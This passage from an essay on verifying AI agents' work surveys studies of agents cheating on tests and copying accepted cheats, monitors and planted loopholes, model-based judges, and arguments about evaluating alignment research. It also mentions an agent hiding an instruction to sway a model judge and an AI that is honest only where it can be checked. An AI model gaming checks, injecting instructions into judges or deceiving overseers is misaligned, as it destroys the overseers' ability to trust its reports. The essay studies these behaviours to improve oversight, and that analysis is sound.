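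Another remedy is to let the system return nothing. Stroebl and colleagues gave an unanswered problem a score of 0 and a wrong program a negative score, so stopping after a few attempts often gave the best result. An agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't pass honestly. Vaid tested something close to this by adding a note to the record to acknowledge that the test was faulty. The note reduced the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied an accepted cheat from 86% to 44%. The share for GPT-5.6 Terra fell by almost half, to 32%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. Warnings from other agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

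Checkers can also improve as people discover new cheats. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by running it on cheats that people had found by hand. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported and used the experience to improve its software for reviewing transcripts. Both say they may have missed some cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, and nobody has to judge whether the agent cheated. This reliably counts how often agents use the planted loopholes, but an agent may find one that nobody planted.

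Repairing a checker closes the known gaps, but a better agent may find others. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect. A sound checker has no such gaps, apart from any undiscovered bugs, but an agent trained to pass it could still learn to meet the written specification in ways nobody wanted. In Koomullil's notes example, no condition required a deleted file to be a draft, so an agent rewarded for every deletion that passed would have a reason to delete finished reports as well.

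## What can be checked when the task has no precise specification?

An agent that tidies notes has written conditions to meet, even if they are incomplete, but many requests come with none. For example, a manager might ask an agent to "improve our onboarding" (the handbook, training and schedule for new employees), or the head of a laboratory might ask one to "find a promising research direction". A checker can still establish much about what the agent did, but not whether the onboarding is better or the research direction is promising.

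A vague task hardly affects permission checks. The company can let the agent edit the handbook but not employment contracts, whatever "improve" means. Effects can be checked only partly. Comparing the files before and after shows which pages changed, and a frame condition can protect everything else, but no postcondition specifies what the changed pages should contain. For the research request, the only lasting effect may be a ten-page proposal. A checker can confirm that the papers it cites exist and that the quotations are accurate, but the proposed research could still produce nothing useful. Purpose, already hard to verify for a refund, is harder to verify here because even the person who made the request may not know for months whether the agent served it.

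Enforcing permissions doesn't make up for a missing specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a test in which a monitor blocked 94% of agents' unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Those tasks were simple transactions with a definite right outcome. For open-ended work, people can try to write the missing specification, have a model judge the result, or agree in advance on a procedure whose verdict they will accept.

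### Turning the request into a specification

The manager could replace the request with an exact one, such as "at least 80% of new employees finish the required training in their first week". A program can check this against the training records. But the agent could meet this target by cutting the training in half. The manager can add a condition to rule that out, and then another for the next shortcut. The result is still a different request from the original, and somebody has to decide whether it is close enough.

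If a model writes the specification, it may also get the meaning wrong. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Most of the translations were valid PDDL, so a syntax check would not have found the errors. The models tested were older, and current ones probably do better. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very uncertain, since each rests on one or two studies.

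A translation into logic can itself be checked against the sentence it came from. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, describe a tool that does this without relying on a language model for the verdict. They call it a "semantic firewall", but it works much like a compiler's validator. A hand-written grammar of English works out the meanings a sentence can have, and ordinary code turns each one into a formula. An SMT solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. For example, "Every student read a book" has two readings:

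> For every student, there is a book that the student read.
>
> There is a book that every student read.

The tool accepts a translation that matches either reading. It rejects a translation only after comparing it with every reading it can find and handle, and abstains if the search is incomplete or the solver runs out of time.

Clark and Katz tested the tool on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. They had made half of the formulas wrong with a single change, such as removing a "not". The tool judged all 2,000 pairs correctly. The best language model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. The comparison overstates the tool's advantage over language models, because the judges were small, older models.

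The tool's main drawback was that it abstained on many correct translations. In another test, on a set of reasoning problems, it abstained on 22% of them. Clark and Katz then let a reasoning program answer a problem only if the tool had accepted the translation of every sentence in it. All the answers were right, but the program answered only 25.5% of the problems in that set, and 70.2% and 56.7% in two others. Because one doubtful sentence blocked a whole problem, a long and detailed request would rarely be accepted.

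In a test on 3,000 translations written by models, the tool wrongly accepted ten. Five of these were errors like translating "Some invoice is not paid" as "No invoice is paid". The grammar permits that reading, but people rarely mean it. The tool can therefore show that a formula is a possible meaning of the sentence, but not that the speaker meant it.

Nor does a faithful translation make a vague word precise. Suppose a model translates "The new handbook is better than the old one" as

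> Better(new, old).

The formula has the same structure as the sentence, so it is a good translation. But the solver treats "Better" only as a name, and the formula doesn't help anyone find out whether the new handbook is better.

### Letting a model judge the result

A model that judges the result doesn't need a definition of "better", because it can apply the word roughly as people do. How well this works depends on the design of the judge. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one called the Universal Verifier for agents that operate a web browser. It works in stages:

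1. A model writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, from the request alone.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot of the episode is to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones for evidence.
3. A model scores the rubric twice, first from the record of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots. Differences can reveal claims that the agent made up.
4. A further pass looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra product in a shopping cart.
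5. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

In early versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the agent against it, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Writing the rubric first prevents this and is similar to how Necula's recipient computes its own verification condition. Models also invented requirements. For example, when a user asked for a concert and some songs by the artists, the agent lost points under an earlier rubric for leaving out ticket information.

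Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, one from the WebVoyager benchmark and one called WebJudge, on two sets of episodes that people had labelled. In this table, false accepts are a share of the failed episodes, and false rejects are a share of the successful ones:

| Judge | Model | False accepts (140 episodes) | False rejects (140 episodes) | False accepts (106 episodes) | False rejects (106 episodes) |
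|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

On the first set, the Universal Verifier wrongly accepted 1% of failures, while the earlier judges, as their developers had set them up, accepted 45% and 22%. Much of that gap is due to the underlying model. With GPT-5.2, the earlier judges wrongly accepted only 10% and 7%, but they also rejected far more good work. The design makes a clearer difference on the second set, where the earlier judges still accepted more than a quarter of the failures even with GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier's weakness is that it rejects almost a third of successful episodes.

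All these rates depend on the human labels, and people often disagreed about whether an agent had succeeded. Two annotators gave different answers on 22 of the 106 tasks in the second set. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.53 to 0.57 between the annotators and 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and their combined labels. The Universal Verifier therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Showing that any judge does better would be hard, because there is nothing more reliable than the human labels to compare it with.

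The annotators also read the verifier's reasoning and could reconsider their verdicts. They changed 34 verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, and the verifier's reasoning cited a cheaper one that the annotator had missed in the same search results. But a persuasive explanation could also lead someone to abandon a correct verdict, and a question like "Is this handbook better?" may have no plain fact that settles it.

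Writing a rubric also requires deciding what users care about. Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site will accept another site, but that users won't accept a warranty they didn't ask for. Most people would probably agree, but whoever writes the judge's instructions is deciding what counts as correct for every user.

### Letting the judge abstain

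A judge that must always answer has to guess when the evidence is poor. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can abstain. The judge first explores the phone or computer the agent used, then turns the request into a list of requirements. It looks for evidence on each requirement in files and databases as well as on the screen, and marks the requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The verdict is success if all the essential requirements are met and failure if any of them is unmet. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

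VeriCUA never marks a requirement as met just because the agent reports that it is. In one episode, the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler judges passed the episode, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage. The table compares it with a judge that only gets the request and the final screenshot:

| Test environment | False accepts, simple judge | False accepts, VeriCUA | Episodes VeriCUA decided | Correct when it decided |
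|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The 7.7% comes from only three of about 40 episodes, so the true rate could be quite different. The OSWorld rate is probably too high, because Sun and colleagues found that in about 18 of the 28 cases behind it, the agent had succeeded and the benchmark's checking program was wrong. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%.

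VeriCUA decided many more episodes when it had better access to evidence. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of episodes when it could inspect only the screen. Reading files and databases raised this to 82%, with the same three false accepts.

No file or database would show whether the onboarding has improved. If VeriCUA's list included that requirement, VeriCUA would probably have to abstain. If the list left it out, VeriCUA could pass a handbook that has every section and is correctly saved but is harder to follow than the old one. Both studies used far more definite tasks, such as shopping, looking up facts and changing settings, so their error rates are little help in estimating how often a model would be wrong on a request like "improve our onboarding".

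### Agreeing on the judge in advance

The travel contract in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* deals with vagueness differently. It requires the hotel to get a rating of at least 7 from the agreed model and prompt, and leaves "good hotel" undefined. A rating counts as correct because the parties agreed to this procedure. The specification "the procedure returns at least 7" is completely precise, and a simple program can check it.

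The manager could do the same, for instance by choosing a model and a prompt to compare the old and new handbooks, or a panel of ten recent employees to vote. Agreeing on the judge beforehand prevents later arguments about the standard, which matters if someone's payment depends on the result. It doesn't make the verdict more accurate. If the model is biased toward long handbooks, a longer one will count as better under the agreement.

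The agent also has a reason to seek a favorable verdict instead of doing good work. It could tailor the handbook to what the model tends to approve, or hide an instruction to the model in the text. Recording each verdict, as in the travel contract, stops the agent from resubmitting the same handbook, but the agent could still change one sentence and submit it as a new version. The parties could limit the number of submissions and let people appeal verdicts, but appeals would bring back the arguments that the procedure was supposed to prevent.

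### Is judging work easier than doing it?

Someone still has to judge whether the specification, rubric or procedure is good. Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), doubts that a non-expert can do this. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to realise that this is impossible, and for the same reason she couldn't tell a competent expert from a confident impostor, or good work from work that only looks good.

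Wentworth is mainly concerned with people who want AI to do alignment research for them, but his argument applies to any expert work. People who can't recognise expert reasoning will also reward the wrong answers when they train a model. Trial and error doesn't help, because they have to notice a failure before anyone can fix it. He advises them to learn more about the subject themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

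A later reviewer of the post counters that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it. Otherwise, someone who had solved a problem would find it no easier to convince people than someone who hadn't, and open debate would be useless. The reviewer still accepts much of the post's argument, including that an AI could deceive its users and that non-experts would struggle to test whether an AI that explains itself well in training also does so on real research. The reviewer thinks outsourcing could work if people move one step at a time and have strong safeguards, some of which nobody yet knows how to build.

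The disagreement is partly about different kinds of work. People can tell whether a phone makes calls without being able to design one, and can read the result of a vaccine trial without being able to develop the vaccine. In these cases, testing the product reveals most of what matters. But somebody has to know how to design the test. Patients' own impressions are a poor test of a drug, since many people feel better after taking a placebo. Wentworth's point therefore still applies, but to the test instead of the product, and experts can design one test that many clients rely on.

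The manager is in a fairly good position on this view. The company could give the new onboarding to a randomly chosen half of its next 200 hires, then compare how many people left and how many mistakes were made in each group after three months. This requires time and enough new hires, but no expertise in teaching.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates research that experiments or formal methods can test from conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He is optimistic about evaluating the first kind, because science has a good record of doing so. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, and experts already disagree about which conceptual work in alignment is any good. Whether a research direction is promising is also mostly a conceptual question until someone has pursued it. A comment on the paper adds that progress in AI capabilities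 eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith suggests automating the testable research first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

Judging a plan before anyone carries it out is harder still, because there is nothing to try out yet. A plan may be too technical to follow, and an ambitious one usually leaves the important decisions for later. Suppose the agent proposes to interview new employees, find out what confuses them, and rewrite the handbook accordingly. A manager who approves this plan has not approved any particular change to the handbook, because the changes will depend on how the agent interprets the interviews. Unless someone checks the later steps as they come up, the manager is trusting the agent's judgement.

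### Evidence about the output and evidence about the process

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes this difference as one between *output-focused* and *process-focused* evidence. Suppose a company has made a new solar cell. Measuring how much electricity it produces gives output-focused evidence that it works, while the success of the company's earlier cells gives process-focused evidence. A favourable report from an independent laboratory counts as output-focused, but one from a laboratory that the company pays for does not, because it is only as trustworthy as the company.

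In these terms, translation validation is output-focused, since the statement R(x, y) doesn't refer to the system that produced y. Carlsmith points out that purely output-focused evidence is rare. One example is checking that two prime numbers multiply to a given number. Anyone can do the multiplication, and for numbers of a reasonable size it makes no difference who supplied them. The usual tests of the solar cell, however, are convincing partly because people know that an ordinary company made it, which is evidence about the process. A vastly more intelligent adversary might be able to build a cell that passes those tests and doesn't work.

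Carlsmith thinks that a good part of the alignment problem comes from losing the ability to rely on output-focused evidence. As AI systems become better at deceiving people and interfering with measurements, or work in areas that people can't follow, people's own checks of the output give weaker evidence. They have to rely more on evidence about the AI, or on other checkers whose reliability doesn't depend on that AI. He doesn't expect this to happen everywhere. People could probably recognise a working cancer cure or solar cell by the usual standards if they had help from AI systems they have reason to trust and could rule out faked data.

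The judges described above combine the two kinds of evidence. The Universal Verifier gives a process score for how well the agent carried out the task and a separate outcome verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it without a password gets a full process score but fails on outcome. Having both results helps a developer find out why an agent failed. But "process" here means the steps of one episode, whereas Carlsmith's term also covers how the agent was built and what it is trying to do.

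### Late effects, unlisted harms and work nobody can follow

Some consequences appear only after the decision. A research direction may take years to succeed or fail, and employees may leave after a year because of something the new handbook led them to expect. Carlsmith observes that trust in any forecast depends on trust in the process that produced it, because nobody can inspect the future. If the decision is reversible, the company can act now and check the results later, so it needs little evidence about the agent. But a laboratory that has to commit its whole budget now can trust an assessment of the proposal's prospects only as much as it trusts whoever made it. Useful evidence would include how accurate the agent's earlier forecasts were.

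Other harms are missing from the rubric because nobody thought of them. No rubric can list everything that might go wrong, so Rosset and colleagues added the separate search for side effects. Like a frame condition, that search works best on changes outside the task, such as the extra product in the cart. A harm can also be part of the work. Suppose the new handbook tells employees to speak to their manager before they report a safety problem. The agent was allowed to edit that page and the sentence is clear, but it may discourage people from reporting. A careful reader would probably notice, so the remedy for ordinary mistakes is to add a reader with different concerns. Evidence about the agent becomes necessary if it might be choosing harms that people reading its work are likely to miss.

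Work that no available judge understands is the hardest case, but part of it may still be checkable. For example, if a research proposal depends on a long mathematical argument, a kernel can check a formal proof of that argument. If the proposal depends on a new concept that no experiment can test yet, other models can review it, but they may make the same mistakes.

Carlsmith suggests several kinds of process-focused evidence for such cases. People might learn to read an AI's motives from its written reasoning or its internal workings, though training can make written reasoning misleading. They might also study how the AI's performance carries over from one level of difficulty to the next. Suppose people can check easy and moderately hard physics problems but not the hardest ones. If an AI trained only on the easy problems also does well on the moderately hard ones, that is some reason to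 trust its answers to the hardest. This argument assumes that the AI behaves the same way where people can't check, which is difficult to test because all the evidence comes from problems they can check. An AI that recognises those problems could be honest only on those.
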